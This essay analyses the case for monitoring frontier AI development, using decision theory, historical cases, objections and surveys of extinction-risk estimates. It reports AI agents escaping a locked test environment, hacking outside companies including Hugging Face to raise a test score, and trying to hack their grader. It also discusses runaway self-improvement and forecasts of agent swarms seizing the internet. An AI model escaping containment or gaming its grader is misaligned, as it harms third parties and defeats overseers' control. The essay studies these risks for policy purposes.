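# Monitoring AI development during a race, and whether an unlikely catastrophe justifies it

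## The two claims behind calls for monitoring

Monitoring of AI development means gathering evidence on what an AI system can do, what it does, and how its developer handles the risk, during training and internal use as well as at release. Academics, campaigners, and the staff and heads of frontier developers have called for it. Frontier developers are the companies that train some of the most capable AI systems (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others). The case for monitoring usually combines two claims. The first is that developers who race each other leave too little time and money to find out whether their systems are dangerous. The second is that oversight is worth having even if an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

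Either claim can hold without the other. A company with no rivals would be under no pressure to hurry, but its systems might still carry a small chance of disaster, and a government could reasonably want them monitored. Or suppose the worst AI could do was misjudge a loan application. A race could still cut testing short and leave customers with faulty products, but ordinary product testing would deal with that without any argument about improbable catastrophes.

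Together, the two claims form an argument for monitoring. A developer gains by being first, and safety tests take time, staff and computing power that could go into the next model, so each developer tests less than it would without rivals. One thing it fails to test for is a small chance of very large harm, most of which would fall on people outside the company. Somebody outside the race can look for that danger at a cost well below the expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability). The argument also assumes that somebody can act in time on what the search finds. The claim about racing is the reason society cannot leave the search to developers, and the claim about small probabilities is the reason the search is worth the money. Neither claim supports the assumption about acting in time, and a scheme that only observes could fail if nobody can respond soon enough.

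### Races, oversight, and AI that runs away or escapes

A race is a competition in which each developer gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI are in such a race. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies competing for market share and investors' cash, with Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order giving officials sixty days to design a voluntary monitoring scheme, under which federal agencies could examine certain models up to thirty days before release, according to Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026). The order covers only the last stage of development and authorises no compulsory licensing. Oversight combines monitoring with the power to act on what it finds. Banks are subject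 to oversight because supervisors read their books, sometimes from a desk inside the bank, and the regulator can order them to change course. Power without a settled way of gathering evidence is different from both monitoring and oversight. In mid-2026 the White House was using emergency powers to stall the most advanced models, and the blogger thezvi complained in *AI #176 Part 2* that the process was opaque and arbitrary.

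Runaway AI is an AI system whose abilities grow faster than people can check or correct them. The usual example is recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and trains a better model, which then does the same, with no person directing the work. Escaping AI is an AI system that acts outside the computers, permissions or tasks its developer set for it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had left a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

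Either danger can occur without the other. A system with modest, fixed abilities can escape a test environment, and a system could improve its successors very quickly without ever leaving its developer's machines. There are recorded escapes, which have done limited damage so far, but a full runaway in self-improvement is still a forecast.

### Prior probability and hazard rate

People state the chance of an AI catastrophe in two forms that are easy to confuse. One is the prior probability, which is the probability someone gives to an event before a particular test or observation. For example, an evaluator about to examine a new model may think there is a 5% chance that it will try to leave its test environment. That 5% is the prior, and the evaluator raises or lowers it after seeing the test result. A catastrophe that has never happened has no past frequency to count, so people have to base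 the prior on argument and judgement.

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. It suits a danger that lasts as long as development goes on. To turn the rate into a probability, one adds it up over the period, which gives the cumulative hazard H, and then computes

P = 1 − e^(−H).

At 1% a month for a year, H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113, or about 11%. (Compounding the monthly risk directly gives nearly the same answer, 1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.114.) The probability is below 12% because each month's risk matters only if nothing has gone wrong in the months before it. A monthly risk that sounds negligible can therefore become hard to ignore over a year, though this calculation is no evidence that 1% is the right rate.

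The rate also doesn't have to stay constant. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison of AI development to a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In terms of hazard, this means people can lower the rate. This matters for pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up. If a company takes twice as long to reach a given capability and the monthly hazard stays the same, the cumulative hazard doubles. A slowdown of this size reduces the total only if the safety work done in the extra time brings the monthly rate below half of what it would have been.

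### Four calls, 2021 to 2026

An early and detailed proposal rests on neither claim. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments should monitor AI because they understand too little about it. They said that face recognition, doctored video and online recommendation systems had spread before officials understood them, and that officials' practice of convening experts case by case was too slow. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as measurement repeated over time to reveal changes.

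Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor the abilities and effects of AI systems already on the market, and to follow the progress of research through publications, benchmark scores and the computing power that projects used. Their model for monitoring the market was a 2019 study in which the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Computing power was to serve as an early warning, because language models grow more capable as developers use more of it to train them. Governments would set the aims and own the core data, and could hire outsiders for parts of the work. Apart from some confidential exchange about security threats, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that officials see only what an ordinary customer could. Training runs and internal use, where a runaway or an escape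 would begin, would therefore be largely hidden from officials.

Both claims appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 that gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Its signatories described an "out-of-control race" among AI laboratories and wrote that the larger a system's possible effects, the more confident its developers should be that it is safe. They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. New public authorities would track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. The signatories said action was needed then because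 AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks. They wanted systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that puts the burden of proof on the developer, so even a modest chance of disaster would block a system.

In July 2026 the call for monitoring came from inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement of a few sentences signed, by one count, by 1,386 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, Clark, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that AI abilities might then grow beyond anyone's understanding or control, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They were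 vague about monitoring. They proposed to build on work already under way to monitor the release of new models, but didn't say what else should be monitored or by whom. The timing is easier to explain, since the statement appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about its agents and a few days before the sixty days in Trump's order ran out.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, filled in much of what the employees had left open. He gave two reasons for writing in September. First, he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he said that in the July attack a swarm of agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack into the grader that scored their performance. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the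 entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This was a personal forecast, and he offered no calculation to support it.

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer with access like an employee's. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as a candidate. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. The next steps are common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In five years, reformers had gone from asking for a customer's access to asking for an employee's.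 Of the four texts, only Amodei's would clearly place observers inside the developer, where a runaway or an escape would start.

### Asking to monitor and asking to stop

The four calls differ in how much restraint they proposed. Whittlestone and Clark did not propose a slowdown, and they hoped that better measurement would also help governments find promising research to fund. The signatories of 2023 wanted a halt. The employees of 2026 wanted the means to slow down if needed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Other reporters lost this distinction, as in the CNN story that 6abc ran under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

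The difference determined who could sign. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, recommends the statement even to readers who doubt the stronger warnings, arguing that the ability to slow down will be needed in many possible futures. This reasoning relies on the claim about small probabilities, which is aimed mainly at people who don't already expect a disaster.

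Amodei wants to slow AI development but not stop it. He thinks the 2023 pause would have achieved little, because models then could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive people very effectively, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra months. He thinks an extra year or two to study today's models would be worthwhile, but in his November follow-up he still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

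Monitoring can be useful even without a slowdown. It is also close to necessary for one, because no company will hold back for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Amodei accordingly treats embedded evaluators as the step that makes promises about pace verifiable. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that governments must see dangerous abilities coming before they can know when to intervene. It recommends compulsory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, with legal protection for employees who speak out. It also concedes that benchmarks often miss the abilities that matter, so a government could receive every report on time and still not learn of a dangerous ability.

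### Objections

Some critics hold that the danger is speculative. Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, relays an argument that fears of superhuman AI come from science fiction and from an older kind of system, which learned by trial and error to pursue a reward and worked well only in small worlds such as video games. Language models work differently, so on this view the fears do not carry over. The argument somewhat weakens confident claims about runaway AI. It is less effective against concerns about escapes, because the agents that broke out in July 2026 were built on language models. It also does not address the claim about racing, since a company can just as easily skimp on tests for ordinary dangers.

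Others worry about who would hold the power. Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026), a polemic from the American right, warns that a new federal regulator would hand a monopoly to OpenAI, Anthropic and other rich firms. It would rather have officials enforce existing laws on fraud, privacy and price fixing. It also lists personal and financial ties between METR's circle and Anthropic's, and reports that METR denies any conflict of interest. Karpf, whose politics are the opposite, wants regulation and agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but doubts that an industry should police itself under a plan written by the leading company. Both complaints concern who does the monitoring, so an evaluator that developers neither choose nor pay would answer much of them, although fixed compliance costs would still burden small companies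 more than large ones.

The most influential objection in Washington is that slowing down hands the lead to a rival. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump turned down Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. Amodei shares part of the worry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* says he insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, and backs limits on the sale of advanced chips to China for that reason. But the objection is about lost time, and monitoring alone need not take much. Sriram Krishnan, then leaving his post as a White House adviser on AI, told an interviewer that a licensing agency would put "sand in the gears" and that holding a model back for several weeks would probably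 hurt American innovation. He was objecting to a power to block releases. An evaluator who reads the records of a training run while it proceeds takes up some staff time and might leak a secret, but does not delay anything just by reading them.

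## Decision theory: when a small probability is enough

An evaluator who reads training records costs little, but a government or company still needs a reason to pay for one. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can help them look for a reason without first settling how dangerous AI is. It usually compares options by expected loss, which weights each possible loss by its probability, so a small chance of a very large loss can count for more than a large chance of a small one.

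### Price's principle and the aviation benchmark

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, turns this into a rule for public debate: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was answering a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harm AI does today.

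Price argues from this principle that the burden of proof is unequal. He takes his examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room examines many patients whose hearts turn out to be sound, because missing a heart attack is a worse mistake than an unnecessary examination. Criminal courts likewise let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price concludes that someone who wants to set aside the danger of extinction from AI has far more to prove than someone who wants it examined. He says experts should also ask how likely they are to be wrong. He does not take a position on how large the danger is.

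Price uses commercial aviation to illustrate how low the threshold should be. Airlines fly about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the risk people might accept from an AI that threatened the whole species.

A rate per flight is hard to apply to AI because nothing in AI development plainly corresponds to a flight. If the equivalent is the release of a frontier model, and companies release fifty a year, a risk of 1 in 10 million per release adds up to 1 in 200,000 a year. If the equivalent is a single task given to an AI agent, and agents carry out a billion tasks a year, the same rate means a hundred disasters a year. The size of the loss also differs. At a probability of 1 in 10 million, the expected number of deaths is 0.000015 for a flight with 150 people aboard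 and 800 for an event that would kill eight billion people. Reducing the second figure to the level of the first would require odds of about 1 in 500 trillion, which nobody could demonstrate for anything.

The comparison with flying works better for one person, whose 1 in 10 million chance of dying is the same whether or not everyone else dies too. But passengers choose to fly, and investigators learn from each crash how to prevent the next, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. The benchmark is useful mainly as a reminder of how much evidence a claim of safety would need. It doesn't help with the smaller decision of whether to look for the danger, which also depends on what looking would cost and achieve.

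### A threshold for monitoring

Let p be the probability that the danger arises in a given year, and L the loss if nobody stops it. Without monitoring, the expected loss is p × L. Monitoring prevents the loss only if evaluators see the danger, which happens with probability q, and somebody then acts in time, which happens with probability a. It therefore removes a share q × a of the expected loss. If its full cost is C, it is worth having when

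p × q × a × L > C, that is, when p > C / (q × a × L).

C has to include the developer's staff time, delays, leaked secrets and needless responses to false alarms, as well as the evaluators' pay.

Some invented numbers help illustrate the rule. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they judge safety measures, which they infer from what people pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death. For 340 million Americans, that makes L $3.4 quadrillion, excluding people abroad and those not yet born. Suppose monitoring is poor, with q and a both at 0.1, so it prevents one disaster in a hundred. The threshold is then 1 in 34,000 a year if monitoring costs $1 billion a year, and 1 in 340 if it costs $100 billion.

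The calculation for a halt is different because a halt works whether or not anybody has seen the danger. If stopping frontier development for a year costs the United States $1 trillion and removes half of that year's risk, the threshold is 1 in 1,700, twenty times the threshold for cheap monitoring. Somebody who puts the danger at 1 in 10,000 a year therefore has reason, on these figures, to pay for monitoring but not to demand a halt. Monitoring is justified at such low probabilities because it is cheap, even though it may reduce the risk only slightly. Somebody who puts the danger at 1 in 100 should not be content with a scheme that leaves 99% of the expected loss in place.

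Racing affects the value of monitoring mainly by lowering a. A company may lose its lead if it pauses after a warning, so it waits for firmer evidence, and a government that fears a foreign rival does the same. Faster development also leaves less time between the warning and the harm, and any detection lag shortens that time further. If a race cuts a from 0.1 to 0.01, the threshold for the $1 billion scheme rises tenfold, to 1 in 3,400. A race that leads developers to skip tests also raises p, so the value of monitoring depends on the product of p and a. If racing triples p and cuts a to a tenth, monitoring is worth 70% less. Racing can therefore weaken the case for a scheme that only observes and strengthen the case for giving somebody the power to act.

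The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how low *a* can fall when *q* is high. Price recounts that engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, had predicted six months earlier that the seals could fail. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers agreed at first and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, one of them asking whether he should wait until April, and the managers then overruled the engineers. The shuttle launched, and seven people died.

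### What a warning is worth

So far p has been a fixed number, but evaluators also change it. Suppose an evaluator starts with a prior of 1% that a new model would do serious damage if released. The test she uses flags 80% of dangerous models and, wrongly, 5% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 575 warnings would be real. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

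P(danger | warning) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14.

A warning raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 1% to about 14%, and a clear result lowers it to about 0.2%. Six in seven warnings are false, even though the test is fairly good, because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones.

The test has value only if its result can change what somebody does. Suppose holding a model back costs $1 billion and removes the danger, while releasing a dangerous model costs $50 billion. Without a test, the developer should release, at an expected loss of $500 million. With the test, it holds back the flagged models, at an average cost of $57.5 million per model tested, and releases the rest, a few of which are dangerous, at an average loss of $100 million per model tested. The expected loss falls to $157.5 million, so the test is worth up to about $340 million each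 time. If a dangerous release cost only $5 billion, the test would be worthless, because a flagged model's 14% chance of being dangerous would not justify the delay. It would also be worthless at $1 trillion, because the developer should then hold back even an unflagged model, which still has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous.

For a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, a delay costing $1 billion would be justified at any probability of catastrophe above 1 in 3.4 million. Someone who started at 1% would need seven clear results in a row to get below that threshold, even if the tests shared no blind spots, and real tests share many. If people with such priors are right, a round of testing before release cannot settle whether a delay is justified, so they have reason to want evidence from inside the development process as well.

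False alarms are the main hidden cost. If monitoring has a 5% chance each year of setting off a needless halt that costs $100 billion, this adds an expected $5 billion a year to a scheme that costs $1 billion to run, and raises the threshold from 1 in 34,000 to about 1 in 5,700. Repeated false alarms also teach people to ignore warnings, which lowers a. The obvious remedy is to respond to a first warning by looking more closely, and keep the expensive response for later, as astronomers do. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, mentions 2024 YR4, an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, whose estimated chance of hitting the Earth rose to 3% in February 2025 before astronomers ruled out the danger. The false alarm did little harm because it only required more observation. Looking more closely at an AI system also takes time, and a developer in a race may have little to spare.

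### What economists would pay

Economists and philosophers have done such calculations with less arbitrary figures. Richard Posner, an American judge, argued in a 2004 book on catastrophes that the value people put on their lives justifies spending heavily to avoid the worst risks. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley take a similar approach, without appealing to future generations. They propose a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

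With a world population under nine billion, each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is still $646 billion, well above the cost. They consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe a better estimate. If they also use milder assumptions about discounting and the value of a life, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

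The cautious version of the calculation has a smaller margin than it seems. It breaks even at a risk reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, and the 0.1 points it assumes is a judgement that Shulman and Thornley illustrate but do not derive. The calculation also reveals little about AI in particular, because they allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3% of the costs they itemise, and do not divide the benefit between the three dangers. Most of the money would go to defence against pandemics. One of the larger items is itself a monitoring scheme for a rare danger, a network that would check waterways and sewage for unfamiliar pathogens and would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run.

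*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) deals with AI alone. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the same value of $10 million per life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

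How much to spend on reducing the risk depends on how effective the spending is, and Jones builds a model of this. In the baseline, AI carries a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. He then varies the assumptions at random in 10 million simulations, with the risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The best share averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the runs. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and the other baseline assumptions are unchanged.

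Jones's large spending figures are hard to reconcile with the value he places on life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of GDP, and in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life, after discounting, at about 120 years of consumption, so reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP. In his March 2025 draft, he seems to compare the cost of one year of spending with the benefit of ten. If so, the draft's shares of GDP are much too high. His finding that a small risk can justify spending nothing would still hold after the correction, and would apply in more cases.

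That finding is compatible with a threshold of 1 in 34,000 a year because the two rest on different assumptions about effectiveness. On his baseline, $1 billion a year for ten years would remove roughly 0.01% of the risk, whereas the monitoring example assumed that the same money removes 1%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that even at a risk of 1%, society should pay at least 10% of consumption every year for a future in which AI is certainly safe, but that certainty is not available. A small probability of catastrophe is therefore enough to justify monitoring only if monitoring reduces it cheaply, and none of these calculations contains evidence that it does.

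Governments actually pay far less. Chevalier, replying to Jones, looks at defence against asteroids, which also threaten everyone and from which no country can protect only itself. She estimates that American programmes cost about $3 billion over ten years and roughly halved a very small risk. The spending makes sense if an American life is worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the figure she takes from Jones. Yet in a 2023 survey only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not do this work. She suggests that people may count extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may be unable to judge whether officials spend enough on something so improbable. She also expects countries to leave others to pay for AI safety, and some to speed up AI development while others hold back.

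### The bomb and the atmosphere

Physicists faced a choice of this kind during the Second World War. In 1942 Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, worried that the heat of the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the planet. He took his calculations to colleagues including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who headed the project's theoretical division, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer took the matter seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. But Bethe disbelieved it "from the first minute", according to a quotation in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, and he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work.

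Teller then worked through the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. A fire in the air can spread only if the reactions produce energy faster than the hot gas radiates it away. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the energy losses exceed the gains at any temperature. Heating the air enough to come close to ignition would in any case take far larger bombs than the project was planning.

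Their report dates from 1946, a year after the first test, and the delay has fed a popular story that the physicists set off the bomb without knowing whether it would kill everyone. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that story false and says physicists at Los Alamos had already ruled out the theory by calculation. Some doubt may still have remained. James Conant, a senior official who watched the test, recalled that the flash lasted so long that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had caught fire.

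In terms of the threshold, p was tiny, L was everything, and C was some of a few physicists' time. A physical calculation could settle the question, so q was high, and a was high because a handful of men could have stopped the work. The physicists made the check even though they believed they were racing Germany, whose project in fact never came close to a bomb. This is good evidence that people in a race can still make a check that hardly slows them down.

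The bomb calculation is weaker evidence that developers can be left to check themselves. The people building the bomb checked the danger themselves, and their report stayed secret until 1973, so no outsider could have caught a mistake in it before then. Bethe (1946) told the public that the concern was "very well taken" and needed detailed examination, but his readers could not see the report. AI developers also can't work out from known laws what a model will do, as the bomb's builders could with the energy balance, so they have to rely on tests with error rates.

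### When the calculation is wrong

Eight years after the report on the atmosphere, weapon designers at Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the case to show that experts can get a calculation badly wrong even when they know the stakes are high.

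Their general point is that an expert who calculates a probability gives it on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a decision needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but one such report in a thousand contains a serious flaw. If this one does, suppose the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, making it about a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues consider a flaw rate of one in a thousand optimistic. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get.

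According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), physicists assessing a collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island, put the chance that it would destroy the Earth below 1 in 5,000 on one set of assumptions, and described this as a comfortable margin. After a critic pointed out problems, they revised the figure to 1 in 50,000 and no longer claimed to judge what risk was acceptable. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that when the estimate is this low, the ceiling on the risk depends almost entirely on the chance that the safety assessment is mistaken.

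The same correction limits how low anyone can put p for AI. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that the yearly danger is one in a million. If she grants a 1% chance that the argument fails, and a 1% chance of disaster in that case, her probability is about 1 in 10,000, which is above the threshold for cheap monitoring. The second 1% is a guess, and the conclusion is no more reliable than that guess. The correction also lowers very high estimates, and it applies to claims about how well monitoring works. If an evaluator says that her test catches 80% of dangerous models, her argument for that figure may also be wrong.

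Critics of this reasoning say that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to disaster, so not dropping it is just as likely to end the world as dropping it, and the two risks cancel out. For runaway AI, there is a described mechanism that could lead to disaster. Its likelihood is disputed, but the risks on the two sides don't cancel by default.

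### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens, if he refuses, to kill more people by magic than have ever lived. The man thinks this is absurd, but if the stranger names a large enough number of victims, the expected loss from refusing exceeds the money in the wallet, however small a probability the man gives to the threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this Pascal's mugging. Anyone who multiplies probabilities by losses without limit can be made to do anything by someone who invents a large enough threat.

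*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) gives three conditions for avoiding the trap. Before acting, one needs a defensible lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the loss, and a survey of other dangers whose probability times loss is at least as large. The monitoring example meets the second condition because it caps the loss at $3.4 quadrillion. The first is harder to meet, since even the low estimates of p are judgements. As for the third, the same money could go towards preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which is a reason to compare what a billion dollars achieves against each danger.

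Economists had a related argument over climate change. Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that if the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly enough as they get worse, the expected loss can be infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis then sets no limit on what people should pay to avoid it. William Nordhaus and others objected that the result depends on special assumptions about the probability distribution and about how bad the worst outcome is. If the loss has a ceiling, the expected loss is finite, and the remaining disagreement is about how large it is.

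In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare people who want extinction from AI treated as a global priority to Pascal, who argued that an infinite penalty in hell makes it rational to believe in God however doubtful his existence. They add that if researchers took this wager seriously, they would want to outlaw advanced chips and bomb data centres, which most do not. Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, replies that surveyed AI researchers give extinction-level harm a probability in whole percentage points, far higher than Pascal's argument needs, and that the losses can be finite and still unacceptable. His reply depends on how reliable those surveys are. A better answer for monitoring is that the threshold in the example is about 1 in 34,000. Governments routinely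 regulate ordinary risks of that size, and someone can accept that threshold without accepting the case for bombing data centres.

### Precaution against precaution

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has long argued that a strict precautionary principle defeats itself. If people must avoid every course that might lead to disaster, they must also avoid the precautions, since those carry risks too. Monitoring AI could concentrate power in the hands of those with access, accustom governments to watching what people do with their computers, or cause a country to lose its lead over a more dangerous rival.

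The threshold rule can include these dangers. Let r be the yearly probability that monitoring itself causes a loss as large as the one it is meant to prevent. The condition becomes p × q × a > r + C / L. In the example, monitoring prevents only one disaster in a hundred, so even r = 1 in 100,000 raises the threshold from 1 in 34,000 to about 1 in 970. Because the stakes are high on both sides, a defender of monitoring has to show that the particular scheme carries little risk of this kind. This is easier to show for an evaluator who reads records and publishes findings than for an agency that can take control of a developer's models.

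Attention is also limited. Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, and fear that concern about extinction will crowd out surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on work. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a similar argument. In this argument, AI threatens human existence only through human frailty, which society has good reasons to reduce anyway, so society need not spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. The paper describes the last step as open to debate. That step is weak because a general effort against human frailty may not address the particular failures that an AI system would exploit. The worry about attention is also less pressing for monitoring than for most proposals, because an evaluator inside a developer can look for bias and security holes as well as for signs of escape.

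### Dangers that give no warning

Richards and colleagues have a more specific reason for patience. They argue that someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories before an AI could do without people, and give an AI control of weapons of mass destruction before it could kill people directly. At each step, they say, people would see the danger growing and could intervene, so they see no need to make preventing extinction a priority now. They also think it sensible that society spends little on stopping asteroids, although by Chevalier's calculations it seems to spend too little.

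If they are right about the checkpoints, q is high, which favours monitoring, since a checkpoint protects people only if somebody is watching it. But their list fits a slow danger that needs its own factories. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 passed none of these checkpoints, although what they did was very far from extinction. Bengio describes a faster route. An AI as good as the best AI researchers could run in hundreds of thousands of copies and might advance from human level to well beyond it within months, while laws and treaties take years. People might then see the warning too late to act on it, so q would be high and a close to zero.

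If a danger gives no sign, q is zero and monitoring is worth nothing, however large the loss. The threshold for a halt does not depend on q, so people who expect such a danger can consistently want development stopped while seeing no use for evaluators. They also have to explain how they know about a danger that leaves no evidence, and how they estimate p. For those who expect some warning but too little time to act on it, the remedy is to agree beforehand who will act, on what signs, and with what powers, so that a does not depend on decisions made during a race.

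## Estimates of how likely the catastrophe is

The threshold rule requires an estimate of p, the yearly chance that the danger arises. Because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, researchers have asked experts and experienced forecasters for estimates, or split the catastrophe into steps and multiplied the steps' probabilities together.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, ran the best-known survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In its most quoted question, respondents give the probability that AI advances will one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

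AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026 but had collected the answers in December 2024. The figures below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

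The doubling of the median is a smaller change than it sounds. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few respondents moving from 5% to 10% can double the median, and the mean rose by only two points. The 2022 round produced a similar oddity. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% for the narrower case in which humans fail to control the AI, even though the narrower case cannot be more likely than the general one. AI Impacts suggested that different people had answered the two questions and that the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

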